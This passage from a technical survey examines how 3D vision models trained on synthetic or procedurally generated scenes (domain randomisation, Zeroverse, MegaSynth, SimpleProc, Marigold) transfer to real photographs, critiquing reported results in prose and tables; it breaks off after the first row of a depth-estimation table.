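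For a model trained on simulated rooms, ε_S is its error on new rooms from the same generator. Eslami and colleagues measured this error, and more simulated rooms can reduce it. Differences in appearance, content and cameras add to the divergence. Pose errors in the real data mainly raise λ, because no model can reliably predict a picture whose recorded camera pose is wrong. Together, the divergence and λ correspond loosely to the transfer gap in scaling laws, which is the error that remains however much synthetic data is added.

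Ben-David and colleagues estimate this kind of divergence by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples. If its error rates on the two sets add up to e, the estimate is 2(1 − e). Random guessing gives e = 1 and a divergence of 0. Perfect separation gives a divergence of 2, so ½ d is 1 and the bound allows the model to be wrong every time. A neural network could surely tell one of DeepMind's rooms from a photograph, so the bound would guarantee nothing for the Generative Query Network.

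The theorem also doesn't apply directly to view synthesis. Its argument relies on the triangle inequality, which holds for classification error but not for squared pixel error, though Ben-David and colleagues note that other error measures lead to other forms of the bound. The theorem can therefore help sort out the causes of failure, but it can't predict how many decibels a model will lose. Transfer can also succeed when the bound is uninformative, as experiments with obviously artificial images have shown.

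### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains a model on simulated images that vary so widely that real ones look like one more variation. In an early test, *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) trained a drone to avoid collisions in simulated corridors. They designed 12 layouts, trained on nine, and randomised the wall textures, lights and furniture. From a single camera image, the network scored each of 41 by 41 possible flight directions by how well the drone would keep clear of obstacles.

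In one real building the drone flew 164 metres with six collisions, an average of 27 metres per collision. In another, with narrower corridors and glossy, plain walls, it averaged 14 metres. A version that had learned only to detect free space within a metre averaged 12 metres in the first building and 8 in the second. The drone also flew partway up a staircase, although no training scene had one. The paper's subtitle describes flight "without a single real image", but according to a later paper by Tobin and others, the network had first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

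That later paper, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, dispensed with real images altogether in some versions. Two of its authors, Tobin and Abbeel, went on to build the epipolar successor to the Generative Query Network. The task here was to locate a simple object on a table from one webcam image:

1. Build a rough simulated copy of the table and place the virtual camera approximately where the real one stands.
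2. For each training image, put the object at a random position and add up to ten other objects as distractors.
3. Give every surface a random texture, which may be a plain colour, a gradient or a checker pattern, and choose the number, position and direction of the lights at random.
4. Move the camera within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres, turn it by up to 0.1 radians and vary its field of view by up to 5 percent.
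5. Render the image and train the network to output the object's true position.
6. Use the network on real images with no further training.

On 480 real images of eight shapes, the detectors were off by about 1.5 centimetres on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. A robot using two of the detectors still grasped its object in 38 of 40 attempts. Removing one kind of variation at a time from training showed which ones mattered. Training without distractors raised the error on real images with distractors from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. Training with a fixed camera raised the error for an object alone from 1.3 to 2.0 centimetres, while leaving out the image noise made almost no difference. Performance also fell sharply when training used fewer than 1,000 different textures.

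The method should work when real images fall within the randomised range. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) points out that engineers usually calibrate the simulator against the real system first, so that random variation around the calibrated settings covers real conditions. Tobin and colleagues did this by hand when they positioned the virtual camera. Outside the range, the method can fail. Sadeghi and Levine's drone flew into a glass door that reflected the corridor, a kind of surface absent from its training.

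Covering the real range of each factor separately may not be enough. Choosing each colour independently at random covers every colour found in a real kitchen but almost never produces the combinations found there. Factors that vary within a real room also have to vary within a simulated one. Changing the lights only between simulated rooms doesn't prepare a model for photographs of one room whose exposure changes from shot to shot.

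View synthesis raises a further difficulty. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) writes the training loss as an average over relevant properties x, such as an object's position, and irrelevant ones e, such as its texture:

loss = E_e E_x E_{y|x,e}[ l(o(x, e), y) ]

Here o(x, e) is the rendered image, y is the correct answer and l measures the error. If y does not depend on e, the network learns to ignore e. This suits a detector, because a cube's position does not depend on its colour. In view synthesis, y is itself an image that includes the texture, so random textures cannot teach the network to ignore texture. The success of randomised detectors is therefore only indirect evidence for scene rendering. Random textures can still be useful, because the network has to copy surfaces from the context images when it cannot guess them from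 experience.

### Experiments that separate the components

Sadeghi and Levine ran one of the earlier tests of appearance alone. They trained networks to mark free space in images of the same nine simulated corridors, with either fixed or random textures and lights, and tested them on 620 real images. The network trained on random textures and lights was clearly better. It also beat a network trained on a realistic scan of a corridor in one of the test buildings. But the scan covered far less variety, so the second comparison doesn't show that realism is useless.

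The clearest recent measurement of appearance comes from driving. In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) rebuilt recorded drives in two Korean districts inside a simulator with matching roads, buildings and vehicles. They then used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to translate the simulator's images into realistic ones. They trained the same object detector on each version of about 24,000 frames and tested it on real images. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100.

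| Training images | Score on real images |
|---|---|
| Raw simulator images | 6.86 |
| Translated simulator images | 33.94 |
| Real photographs of the same drives | 37.59 |

Translation closed 88 percent of the gap while leaving the simulated scenes largely unchanged, so appearance was evidently the main obstacle for this detector. The remaining 3.65 points are partly due to errors in the translation and in the reconstruction, which misplaced the corners of the vehicles' boxes by 0.57 metres on average. But the translator had trained on the real frames paired with these simulator images, so the result shows how much realistic appearance helps but is not an example of learning without real photographs.

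In the reverse test, a detector trained on real images scored 52.2 on real validation frames and 24.8, or 48 percent as much, on the raw simulator versions of those frames. The detector trained on raw simulator images had reached only 18 percent of the real-trained detector's score on photographs. The test sets differ, but training on photographs seems to transfer to renderings much better than the reverse.

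All these figures concern object detection on roads. A detector needs to recognise a car, whereas a view synthesis model has to reproduce its pixels consistently from several angles. Translated images that each look convincing could still be inconsistent with each other, the same problem that blurred the splats in *Dehaze-then-Splat*.

*What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Zero-Shot Stereo Matching?* (Yan, Raistrick and Deng, 2025) studies indoor scenes in more detail. Stereo matching measures how far each point shifts between images from two side-by-side cameras, which gives the point's depth. Like view synthesis, it depends on matching surfaces across views, but the network doesn't have to produce a new image. For each variant of the training data, Yan and colleagues rendered 5,000 image pairs of procedurally generated rooms, trained the same network from scratch and tested it on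 real photographs. The full recipe adds 10 to 30 objects floating in mid-air to furnished rooms, with many materials, varied lighting and cameras 4 to 40 centimetres apart. The table gives the percentage of badly matched pixels (lower is better) on three test sets. Middlebury shows indoor scenes, and Booster focuses on shiny and transparent surfaces.

| Training rooms | Middlebury 2014 | ETH3D | Booster |
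|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 6.60 | 3.92 | 10.60 |
| No floating objects | 12.52 | 4.47 | 16.40 |
| No furniture | 8.35 | 4.39 | 12.72 |
| No materials on objects | 9.02 | 3.48 | 14.07 |
| One matt material on objects | 7.21 | 2.77 | 12.73 |
| Ordinary room lighting | 6.91 | 3.81 | 10.45 |
| Cameras 4–10 cm apart | 9.60 | 2.89 | 17.03 |
| Cameras 20–30 cm apart | 7.01 | 14.05 | 8.96 |

Floating objects are unrealistic, but removing them from the training scenes nearly doubled the error on Middlebury. Removing the furniture also hurt accuracy, so the network benefited from both plausible rooms and random shapes. Lighting made little difference. Camera spacing mattered most on ETH3D, where the error more than tripled when the training cameras were all far apart. Several narrower recipes did better than the full one on one test set and worse on another. For example, using a single matt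 material gave the best result on ETH3D but a poor one on Booster. Randomisation reduces accuracy when the test images cover only part of the range. *FoundationStereo* (2025) follows a similar broad recipe, with random camera spacing and focal length and both chaotic and realistic layouts.

Yan and colleagues also measured how much realistic furniture placement helps. The error on Middlebury was 6.15 percent with a slow solver that placed furniture carefully and 6.60 percent with a faster, cruder one. The cruder solver and cheaper rendering let them make 30,000 stereo pairs for the cost of 5,000, and the error fell to 5.63 percent. Realistic layout therefore helped stereo matching, but less than spending the same budget on more pairs.

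Khanna and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion for navigation. They trained simulated robots to find a named object, such as a bed, and tested them in the HM3DSem scans. Robots trained in 122 of the hand-designed houses succeeded in 19.15 percent of attempts, compared with 9.33 percent for robots trained in 122 ProcTHOR homes of similar size and 12.53 percent for those trained in 10,000 ProcTHOR homes. Robots trained on other real scans succeeded in 48.1 percent, so the hand-designed houses closed only a small part of the gap between ProcTHOR homes and real scans.

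This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of content, because the hand-designed houses also looked more like the scans. Appearance probably mattered less than usual, though, because the robots processed images with CLIP, a fixed encoder already trained on real images. The tests also used renderings of scanned buildings, which have holes and other faults that photographs don't.

The difference between the two studies makes sense given their tasks. A robot looking for a bed benefits from having learned that beds are found in bedrooms, while a stereo network only has to match surfaces. View synthesis matches surfaces where the context images overlap and infers what the room contains where they don't. With many overlapping views, it should rely mostly on matching, which fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that rooms without recognisable furniture can be useful training data.

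## Rendering real scenes after training on random shapes

Two teams that share several members have trained view synthesis models on shapes that don't resemble any particular object. Xie and colleagues did this for single objects, and Jiang and colleagues then did it for whole rooms with a dataset called MegaSynth. Both teams argue that reconstructing a scene from several views is a low-level task that requires hardly any knowledge of real objects. If they are right, differences in content between simulated and real rooms should matter little, and nobody would have to model furniture for training. The geometry behind this argument is sound, but the teams tested it mostly on renderings, with mixed results.

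### Why random shapes might be enough

With known cameras, the main thing missing at each pixel of an input image is the distance to the surface there. Let x₁ be the pixel's position, written as (column, row, 1), let K₁ hold the lens parameters, and let d be the unknown depth. In the first camera's coordinates, the surface point is

X = d K₁⁻¹ x₁

For a second camera, R and t convert the first camera's coordinates to its own by a rotation and a shift. The same point then appears in the second image at

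x₂ ∼ K₂(R X + t) = K₂(d R K₁⁻¹ x₁ + t)

where ∼ means that the two sides are equal after division by the third coordinate. Everything on the right is known except d. Changing d moves x₂ along the epipolar line, and the correct d is normally the one at which the patch around x₂ looks like the patch around x₁.

For two identical cameras side by side, a distance b apart and with a focal length of f pixels, the formula reduces to

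shift = f b / d

In an image 256 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, the focal length f is about 222 pixels. If the cameras are half a metre apart, a point 3 metres away shifts by 37 pixels between the images, and a matching error of one pixel changes the estimated depth by about 8 centimetres. The calculation is the same whether the point is on a sofa or a random shape.

Both teams used GS-LRM, a transformer that receives posed images and outputs one splat for every input pixel. The pixel already supplies most of the splat's colour, so the network mainly has to find the depth. The Generative Query Network's task was harder because it had to redraw every surface from a compressed code. Jiang and colleagues point out that structure-from-motion and NeRF reconstruct scenes without having learned anything about objects.

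Matching doesn't always work, however. Patches of a white wall look alike, identical chairs can be mistaken for one another, and a surface that appears in only one image has no match. In these cases a network needs a prior about what scenes usually look like. It can learn from random shapes that surfaces are mostly continuous and that flat ones tend to stay flat, but not that a chair usually has four legs.

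Networks can learn to match patches without being explicitly trained to. In *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) studied three transformers that predict depth and camera poses. Nobody had trained these models to compute the matrix F that defines the epipolar lines, but a small extra network could recover it from their internal features. In two of the models, the recovered matrix suddenly became accurate in the middle layers. Attention in those layers linked patches that showed the same point. The team disabled such links and confirmed that the geometric information depended on them.

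The same study found that the models also use learned priors. When the team covered parts of the images, the models inferred matches without visible evidence for them. *Understanding Multi-View Transformers* (2025) reports that early layers of one of these models, DUSt3R, link patches with a similar appearance or category, and that later layers link only patches showing the same point. A network trained on random shapes wouldn't have learned the categories, so it would have only appearance to start from. These studies make the low-level argument plausible, but they don't establish that networks do equally well without knowledge of objects.

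### Zeroverse and its random objects

Xie and colleagues call their dataset Zeroverse, after the human-made collection Objaverse that it was meant to replace. A program builds each object as follows:

1. Draw one to nine primitives from five kinds: cube, sphere, cylinder, cone and torus (a ring). About 70 percent of objects get five or fewer.
2. Stretch each primitive by random factors, rotate it and put it at a random position inside a cube. The pieces may overlap or float apart.
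3. Give each surface a random texture from an image library.
4. With a probability of one half for each surface, apply a height field, a smooth random map of bumps and hollows.
5. In 40 percent of objects, cut out a piece in the shape of another primitive, an operation called a boolean difference. In another 20 percent, use wireframes, which keep only a primitive's edges as thin bars. Leave the remaining 40 percent as they are.

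The cuts produce hollows like those of bowls and hats, and the wireframes stand in for railings and baskets. The textures look realistic close up, but the objects aren't recognisable as anything in particular.

The team trained GS-LRM on 400,000 of these objects, with 32 rendered views of each, and compared it with the same network trained on Objaverse. The table gives PSNR in decibels. Amazon Berkeley Objects contains 3D models of household products, and OmniObject3D contains scans of real objects. The first four rows use images of 512 by 512 pixels and fixed input cameras, and the others use random input cameras.

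| Test objects | Input views | Trained on Objaverse | Trained on Zeroverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Scanned Objects | 8 | 33.23 | 31.62 |
| Google Scanned Objects | 4 | 30.52 | 28.49 |
| Amazon Berkeley Objects | 8 | 30.92 | 28.71 |
| Amazon Berkeley Objects | 4 | 29.09 | 25.40 |
| OmniObject3D | 8 | 29.32 | 25.81 |
| Objaverse, held out | 8 | 28.37 | 25.88 |
| Zeroverse, held out | 8 | 26.48 | 28.23 |
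| OpenIllumination | 8 | 14.02 | 14.44 |

Xie and colleagues describe the Zeroverse model as competitive and saw no significant difference in visual quality. With eight fixed views, it had 45 percent more squared error on Google Scanned Objects and 66 percent more on Amazon's products, but its scores are high for a network that never trained on a recognisable object.

With only four views, the gap on Amazon's products widened from 2.2 to 3.7 dB, meaning the Zeroverse model's squared error was 2.3 times the other model's. This follows from the low-level argument, because fewer views leave more of the surface unseen and unmatched. Xie and colleagues likewise attribute most of the gap to parts that no input view shows. In their example images, the Zeroverse model did about as well as the other model where the input views covered the object, but poorly elsewhere. They don't expect Zeroverse to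 work for reconstruction from a single image, where there is nothing to match.

Missing surfaces may not explain the whole gap. The Objaverse-trained model did worse than the Zeroverse-trained one on held-out Zeroverse objects, so each model was better on the kind of shape it was trained on. Longer training improved both models but widened the gap, because the Objaverse-trained model improved more. At 256 pixels and with eight views, the difference on Google Scanned Objects grew from 1.12 dB after the standard number of training steps to 1.65 dB after twice as many.

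### Which shapes helped, and which broke training

Xie and colleagues also trained versions without some of the shape operations. Leaving out the boolean cuts lowered PSNR on Google Scanned Objects from 30.78 to 29.82 dB, and the model got the structure of hollow objects wrong. In a smaller experiment with 120,000 objects, leaving out the height fields lowered PSNR by about 1 dB. Leaving out the wireframes changed the score by only 0.03 dB, but the model could no longer reconstruct chair legs and railings properly. Thin bars cover few pixels, so getting them wrong barely changes a score averaged over the whole image.

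So the training shapes have to include the kinds of local structure found in real objects, even if no whole object looks real. This somewhat weakens the low-level argument, because a network that had learned fully general matching would not need hollow training objects to reconstruct a bowl.

Overly complex shapes made training diverge, though. When 80 percent of the objects had boolean cuts, the gradients (the signals that adjust the network's weights) grew until the run failed. The same happened at 60 percent, even after the team reduced the weight of the perceptual loss, a training term similar to LPIPS. Limiting the size of the splats or the angle between views prevented this at 60 percent.

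The final recipe of 40 percent cuts and 20 percent wireframes was a compromise. Another run suggests that most of these cuts weren't needed, at least for the average score. With cuts in only 8 percent of objects and no wireframes, the model reached 30.86 dB, slightly higher than with the final recipe. Apparently, a fairly small number of examples was enough for the network to learn about hollows.

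### The test on photographed objects

OpenIllumination is the test set in the table closest to ordinary photography, since it consists of photographs of real objects under controlled lighting. The two models have nearly equal scores on it, which Xie and colleagues count as further evidence that the Zeroverse model is competitive. But both scores are around 14 dB, which means a typical pixel error of about 50 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. Both models essentially failed, so their similar scores are little evidence of whether random shapes are a good substitute for real ones.

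The scores also don't show whether the lighting, the cameras or something else caused the trouble. Objaverse training images are renderings too, so neither model had trained on photographs of objects. The comparison can show how much recognisable objects help a model, but it can't measure the synthetic-to-real gap.

Adding Zeroverse to Objaverse didn't help either. With equal numbers of training steps, a model trained on both scored 32.11 dB on Google Scanned Objects, compared with 33.12 for Objaverse alone and 31.15 for Zeroverse alone. The mixed run included less training on realistic shapes than the Objaverse run. Xie and colleagues suggest that Objaverse already has enough objects for this task, and that random shapes would be more valuable for whole scenes, where data is scarce.

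### MegaSynth's random rooms

Jiang and colleagues took up that suggestion. They trained on 6,723 of the roughly 10,000 scenes in DL3DV, which they describe as the largest clean collection of real scenes. MegaSynth, by comparison, has 700,000 scenes.

Each room starts as a box 17 to 30 units wide and 10 to 15 units high. The program fills it with smaller boxes that reserve space for objects. Two to five of these are large, and four to eight are small and sit on the ground or on top of a large one. Others hang from the ceiling or stick out from the walls. Most rooms also contain wireframes, thin sticks and flat slabs parallel to the walls, because real buildings have many edges at right angles.

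The program then fills each reserved space with cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones in equal proportions, using four to nine shapes for a large object and two to five for a small one. Height fields make most of the surfaces uneven. Polished surfaces and glass appear more often than they would if materials were chosen uniformly at random. The textures come from existing image collections, and *Supplementary of MegaSynth* gives MatSynth as an example.

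All rooms have uniform background light. In 60 percent of them, the sun also shines through windows cut into the walls, which sometimes have glass or bars. Two to five light bulbs and some glowing sticks add more light, occasionally strong enough to imitate a lamp in a dark room.

Of the 48 cameras in each room, 36 are in the outer part and face the centre, while 12 are further in and point in more varied directions. All keep a minimum distance from objects, and their fields of view range from 45 to 70 degrees. Randomly placed cameras tend to be far apart, so the team added scenes with closer spacing to resemble the way people film. MegaSynth doesn't reproduce the contents of real rooms, but its designers made the structure, lighting and cameras more realistic.

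The simulator knows the depth at every pixel, and the training loss uses it. Each splat belongs to a pixel of an input view, so its correct centre is

c = o + z r

where o is the camera's position, r is the pixel's line of sight and z is the depth, measured in multiples of r. If ĉ is the centre that the network predicts, the full loss for a synthetic scene is

loss = MSE + 0.2 × perceptual loss + 0.4 × M × smoothL1(c, ĉ)

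The last term, the geometry loss, penalises splats in the wrong place. SmoothL1 grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones, and M removes very distant points from the sum. Training on MegaSynth corrects every splat directly, whereas training on photographs penalises a misplaced splat only if it makes some target image look wrong.

### Adding random rooms to real photographs

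The main experiments use both MegaSynth and the photographs in DL3DV, usually by training on MegaSynth first and then fine-tuning on DL3DV. The table shows PSNR for GS-LRM at 128 by 128 pixels. Hypersim is the only test set made of rendered images. The last column combines Mip-NeRF 360 with Tanks and Temples.

| Training data | Input views | DL3DV | Hypersim | Mip-NeRF 360 and Tanks and Temples |
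|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL3DV | 32 | 24.60 | 23.89 | 19.93 |
| DL3DV and MegaSynth | 32 | 25.75 | 25.46 | 21.19 |
| DL3DV | 8 | 18.31 | 18.43 | 15.59 |
| DL3DV and Kubric | 8 | 18.28 | 18.46 | 15.49 |
| DL3DV and 3D-FRONT | 8 | 18.40 | 18.48 | 15.63 |
| DL3DV and MegaSynth | 8 | 19.58 | 19.88 | 16.72 |

With 32 views, adding MegaSynth raised PSNR by 1.2 to 1.6 dB. A second model at higher resolution gained up to 1.8 dB. The 1.26 dB gain in the last column means about 25 percent less squared error on photographs of places unlike those in DL3DV. This is the paper's best evidence that training on random rooms helps models render real ones. Gains on DL3DV were larger indoors than outdoors, as one would expect from training on rooms.

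Extra training time probably doesn't explain the improvement. Training on both datasets in a single run scored 25.33 dB on Hypersim, close to the 25.46 dB from pre-training followed by fine-tuning. The geometry also improved, with the average relative depth error on Hypersim falling from 0.291 to 0.258.

Training with Kubric or 3D-FRONT raised or lowered the scores by at most 0.1 dB. Kubric's million scenes contain realistic objects, and professional designers laid out 3D-FRONT's 6,000 rooms, so realism evidently doesn't guarantee useful training data. In a user study, people ranked MegaSynth first for difficult geometry and DL3DV first for diversity, and always ranked 3D-FRONT last. Jiang and colleagues conclude that complexity and variety matter more than realism.

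That conclusion fits the results, but the three synthetic datasets differ in much more than realism. MegaSynth has over a hundred times as many rooms as 3D-FRONT, and its designers chose the cameras specifically for this task. If the Kubric and 3D-FRONT runs didn't use the geometry loss, that may also explain part of the difference. A cleaner test would put recognisable furniture into MegaSynth's rooms and keep everything else the same. Yan, Raistrick and Deng came closer to this in their stereo experiments, where the network did best with both furniture and random floating objects.

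The paper's own ablations show how much the depth labels matter. The table gives PSNR on Hypersim for versions with 100,000 random rooms.

| Version of MegaSynth | Trained on MegaSynth alone | After fine-tuning on DL3DV |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rooms, no geometry loss | 17.18 (run failed) | 18.44 (run failed) |
| Full rooms, no geometry loss | 18.71 (run failed) | 21.87 (run failed) |
| Full rooms with geometry loss | 20.72 | 25.12 |

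The basic rooms had only four kinds of object, no thin structures, unvaried materials and uniform light. Without the geometry loss, training became unstable and stopped partway, even with the full rooms. Both unstable versions scored below the 23.89 dB of a model trained on DL3DV alone, even though they were fine-tuned on the same photographs. With the geometry loss, training was stable and the score rose to 25.12 dB. Enlarging the dataset to 700,000 rooms added only about 0.3 dB.

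In these runs, random shapes helped only when the simulator also supplied correct depths, which DL3DV's photographs don't provide. MegaSynth may therefore help as much because its labels are exact as because a scene's contents don't matter.

### Training on random rooms alone

The MegaSynth abstract goes further and states that models trained only on MegaSynth "perform comparably to those trained on real data". This overstates the evidence in the paper's tables, which is the Hypersim comparison described earlier. The MegaSynth model's PSNR there was 21.50 dB, 2.4 dB below the DL3DV model's. It also did worse on LPIPS (0.272 against 0.195) and SSIM (0.719 against 0.806).

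The MegaSynth model still scored 0.8 dB higher than splats fitted separately to each Hypersim scene, which reached 20.67 dB from the same number of views. What the network learned from random rooms alone carried over to realistic furnished ones, and helped more than several minutes of optimisation per scene.

Hypersim is rendered, though, so this comparison includes no real rooms, and neither the paper's tables nor its supplement give scores on photographs for a model trained on MegaSynth alone. The gap on photographs would probably be larger than 2.4 dB, because only the MegaSynth model would be outside its training domain, whereas Hypersim is unfamiliar to both models, since one trained on photographs and the other on crude renderings. Lim and colleagues' experiments with car detectors also suggest that moving from photographs to renderings is easier than the reverse.

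Jiang and colleagues compare example pictures from the two models. They report that the models perform similarly in most scenes, but that the MegaSynth model is much worse on complicated geometry and in very large scenes, both of which are hard to build from random primitives. Both failures suggest that the real scenes lie outside the range of the training rooms, so a better generator might fix them without any recognisable objects. For example, a network might learn to handle trees from training scenes that contain enough thin, branching structures at suitable distances.

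If the MegaSynth model lacks only a prior for unseen surfaces, more input views should shrink its disadvantage, as they did for Zeroverse objects. But Jiang and colleagues trained models with 8, 16, 24 and 32 views and found that the gap stayed almost constant. They attribute the gap to the missing semantics, but conclude that semantics aren't a main driver of reconstruction quality because the gap barely changed. According to the caption of their graph, one model was trained only on real data and the other only on MegaSynth, but according to the text, the second was trained on both.

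If the caption is right, the constant gap counts against unseen surfaces as the explanation. More views reveal more of the room, so a model that hasn't learned what rooms contain should be at less of a disadvantage as views are added. A disadvantage that persists with 32 views more likely comes from the appearance of surfaces, the range of shapes or the scale of the scenes.

The network also learns patterns specific to random rooms. Jiang and colleagues stopped pre-training at the lower resolution after 75,000 of 120,000 planned steps. When they continued, the model overfitted to MegaSynth and the later fine-tuning on photographs failed. Matching is the same in every domain, so the model must have overfitted to something else, such as the typical distances, textures or shapes of the synthetic rooms.

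Even a model trained only on MegaSynth is usually influenced by photographs indirectly. Perceptual losses normally use a network trained on photographs, and material collections often include photographed surfaces. Neither gives the model examples of real rooms, but both may give it some information about how real surfaces look.

### Changing the random shapes

*SimpleProc* (Ma, Raistrick and Deng, 2026), the most direct follow-up, uses photographs to test a network trained on random shapes, but the network estimates depth rather than drawing new views. Its task is multi-view stereo, in which a network receives several images with known cameras and estimates the depth at each pixel of one of them. Like view synthesis from many views, this task relies heavily on matching.

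Their generator makes shapes with smooth curves instead of assembling primitives. It starts with a closed outline, either a distorted star or a band around a wandering line, and sweeps it along a random path through space while changing its size and form. It then roughens and colours the surface with simple mathematical patterns of bricks, waves and noise and, unlike MegaSynth, needs no library of texture images. Half the scenes have a room-shaped box around them, and half have tiny objects scattered over the ground.

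Ma and colleagues trained three versions of the same network, MVSAnywhere, each on 8,000 images. The first set of images came from SimpleProc, the second from MegaSynth, and the third from the network's usual training data, a mixture of eight curated datasets made from video games, artists' scenes and scanned objects. They tested each version on photographs from five real datasets: KITTI (roads), ScanNet (indoor rooms), DTU (small objects), ETH3D (a mixture of places) and Tanks and Temples (also a mixture). The table gives the percentage of pixels with sufficiently accurate depth (higher is better).

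| Training images | KITTI | ScanNet | ETH3D | DTU | Tanks and Temples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight curated datasets | 55.68 | 56.83 | 80.54 | 93.39 | 79.54 | 73.20 |
| MegaSynth | 54.09 | 49.62 | 79.70 | 94.00 | 78.26 | 71.13 |
| SimpleProc | 65.64 | 53.29 | 85.57 | 96.05 | 85.12 | 77.13 |

These results support the general argument better than anything in the MegaSynth paper. A network trained on meaningless shapes estimated depth in real photographs more accurately than one trained on an equal number of curated images, except on ScanNet. The network trained on MegaSynth's rooms came last on average, but it scored within about two percentage points of the one trained on curated images on every test set except ScanNet.

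The comparison is somewhat unfair to MegaSynth. Its makers designed the cameras for view synthesis with 32 inputs, so Ma and colleagues had to pick groups of eight neighbouring views by the angles between them. They also tuned SimpleProc on one half of each real test set and reported scores on the other half. SimpleProc's training images included no photographs from these datasets, but the team used photographs with measured depths to choose its rules. That is a legitimate way to design a simulator, though it weakens any claim that the recipe was developed without real data. All three cases used the same MVSAnywhere network, so each version could have benefited from any earlier training on real images.

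The choice of random shapes again mattered in the ablations. On the tuning halves, cubes, spheres and cylinders gave an average of 71.81 percent, the swept shapes gave 76.77, and a mix of the two gave 75.18. MegaSynth may have done worse partly because it uses primitives, which have few kinds of curve and edge, although it roughens them with height fields. The average also rose with more objects per scene, from 70.64 percent for one large object to 75.88 for eight.

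Camera variation had an effect of similar size. Giving every camera the same narrow field of view lowered the average from 75.88 to 69.37 percent. Replacing patterned surfaces with plain colours lowered it by only about 2 points. A simulator for matching tasks can therefore leave out object categories, but it still needs a good range of surfaces and cameras.

Other researchers have reused these generators for different tasks. *Semantic-Free Procedural 3D Shapes Are Surprisingly Good Teachers* (2024) builds 150,000 random shapes and 2,000 MegaSynth-style rooms to train networks that process 3D point clouds. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Depth Anything V2, which estimates depth from a single image, on MegaSynth and reduced its relative error on Hypersim from 0.213 to 0.158. With only one image, the model can't match features across views, so the improvement must come from something else,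 perhaps exact depth labels or exposure to rendered interiors.

Matching can fail on real photographs when objects move between shots. In KITTI, the SimpleProc network treats moving cars as stationary and misjudges their distance. The eight-dataset network handled the highlighted examples better, possibly because it had learned where cars usually are.

The results on ScanNet point to a more general limit, because many regions of its images don't appear in the neighbouring views and the network has to estimate their depth from a single image. The curated mixture, which includes similar interiors, gave better results there, although ScanNet's measured depths are also noisier than those of the other sets. ScanNet remained an exception when Ma and colleagues increased their dataset to 352,000 images. Without ScanNet, the network slightly outperformed the published MVSAnywhere model (86.62 against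 86.25 percent), but with ScanNet included it did worse (79.99 against 81.80 percent). The team suggests adding a small amount of real indoor data.

Training on realistic synthetic furniture does not necessarily supply the missing knowledge either. In *Seen2Scene* (2026), a model that completes partly observed rooms was trained only on the designer-made interiors of 3D-FRONT. Given the layout of a real room with clothes draped over an office chair, it generated only part of the chair.

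## Recovering the shape of real rooms after training on simulated ones

Some models recover a room's shape instead of producing pictures of it. The networks trained on SimpleProc output depth, while others output the positions of walls and doors, or a complete surface. Researchers have trained several such models on simulated scenes and tested them on real rooms. Jiang and colleagues report no such test for a view synthesis model trained only on random rooms, so models that recover shape provide more direct evidence about whether training on simulated rooms works for real ones.

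### Why shape may transfer more easily than appearance

A picture of a room depends on the room's shape S, its appearance A (materials and lights) and the camera g:

image = R(S, A, g)

A depth network receives this image and must output D(S, g), the distance to the surface at each pixel. A view synthesis model receives several such images and must output R(S, A, g′), the picture from a new camera g′. Repainting a wall changes A, so it changes the picture but not the depths, which depend only on S and g. Domain randomisation therefore suits depth networks, as it suited Tobin and colleagues' object detectors.

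Real and simulated depth maps look more alike than real and simulated pictures do. A plain simulated wall has the same depth map as a real wall at the same distance, but its picture may lack stains, sensor noise and changes of exposure. A depth network trained in simulation has therefore learned to produce the right kind of output, even though it wasn't trained on photographs. It doesn't have this advantage when a real room contains shapes that were missing from the simulated ones.

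Some tests of shape are also more lenient. Networks that estimate depth from one image often don't determine the overall scale and offset, so the test fits these two numbers to the true depths before scoring. This removes the kind of scale error that Viruthshaan and Rodrigo had to correct in their view synthesis pipeline.

### Labels from sensors and from simulators

Simulation is attractive for this task because real depth is hard to measure. *T3lescope* (Noguchi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the laser-scanned surfaces of ScanNet++ lack windows, mirrors and anything behind the furniture. According to *Marigold V2* (Pavlovic, Wandel and colleagues, 2026), networks trained on sensor data inherit the sensors' errors on transparent and reflective surfaces. A simulator avoids both problems because it stores the position of every window pane and chair leg.

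Simulated labels also have faults. Pavlovic and colleagues found noisy depths around thin objects in Hypersim. Its renderer samples light paths at random, so a pixel on the edge of a thin object may get the depth of either the object or the background. A network can't predict which, but penalising it pixel by pixel trains it to fit these random values. They instead compared the predicted and true depths within each block of 5 by 5 pixels as two sets of values, ignoring each value's position in the block. This reduced the error at object edges from 0.449 to 0.352 on their measure and left the average depth error almost unchanged.

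A window pixel shows both the pane and the room behind it, so its depth could mean the distance to either. Hypersim's labels give the distance to the pane, and the network trained on them learned to predict that distance. Pavlovic and colleagues then fine-tuned it on another synthetic dataset that labels the surface behind the glass. On held-out images from that dataset, the average error fell from 13.7 to 8.2 percent. Simulated depth is exact only for the surface the designers chose to label, and a view synthesis model often needs both.

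### Depth from a single photograph

A single image does not determine depth, so a network has to rely on what it has learned about scenes. *Repurposing Diffusion-Based Image Generators for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) introduced Marigold, which takes that knowledge from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion to output depth maps used only rendered images and took a couple of days on one graphics processor. The resulting model worked on real datasets it had not trained on. A longer account, *Marigold* (2025), reports much better reconstructions of flat surfaces, especially walls.

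Marigold V2, published in September 2026, is trained on the same two simulated datasets, Hypersim for interiors and Virtual KITTI for drives. The table gives its average relative error in percent on five sets of real scenes, alongside that of other models. This error is the mean of |predicted − true| / true after fitting scale and offset, so lower is better. NYUv2 and ScanNet show rooms, KITTI shows roads, and the other two are mixed. The last two rows show models trained on far larger collections.

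| Model | Training images | NYUv2 | ScanNet | KITTI | ETH3D | DIODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marigold | 74,000, all rendered | 5.5 | 6.4 | 9.9 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
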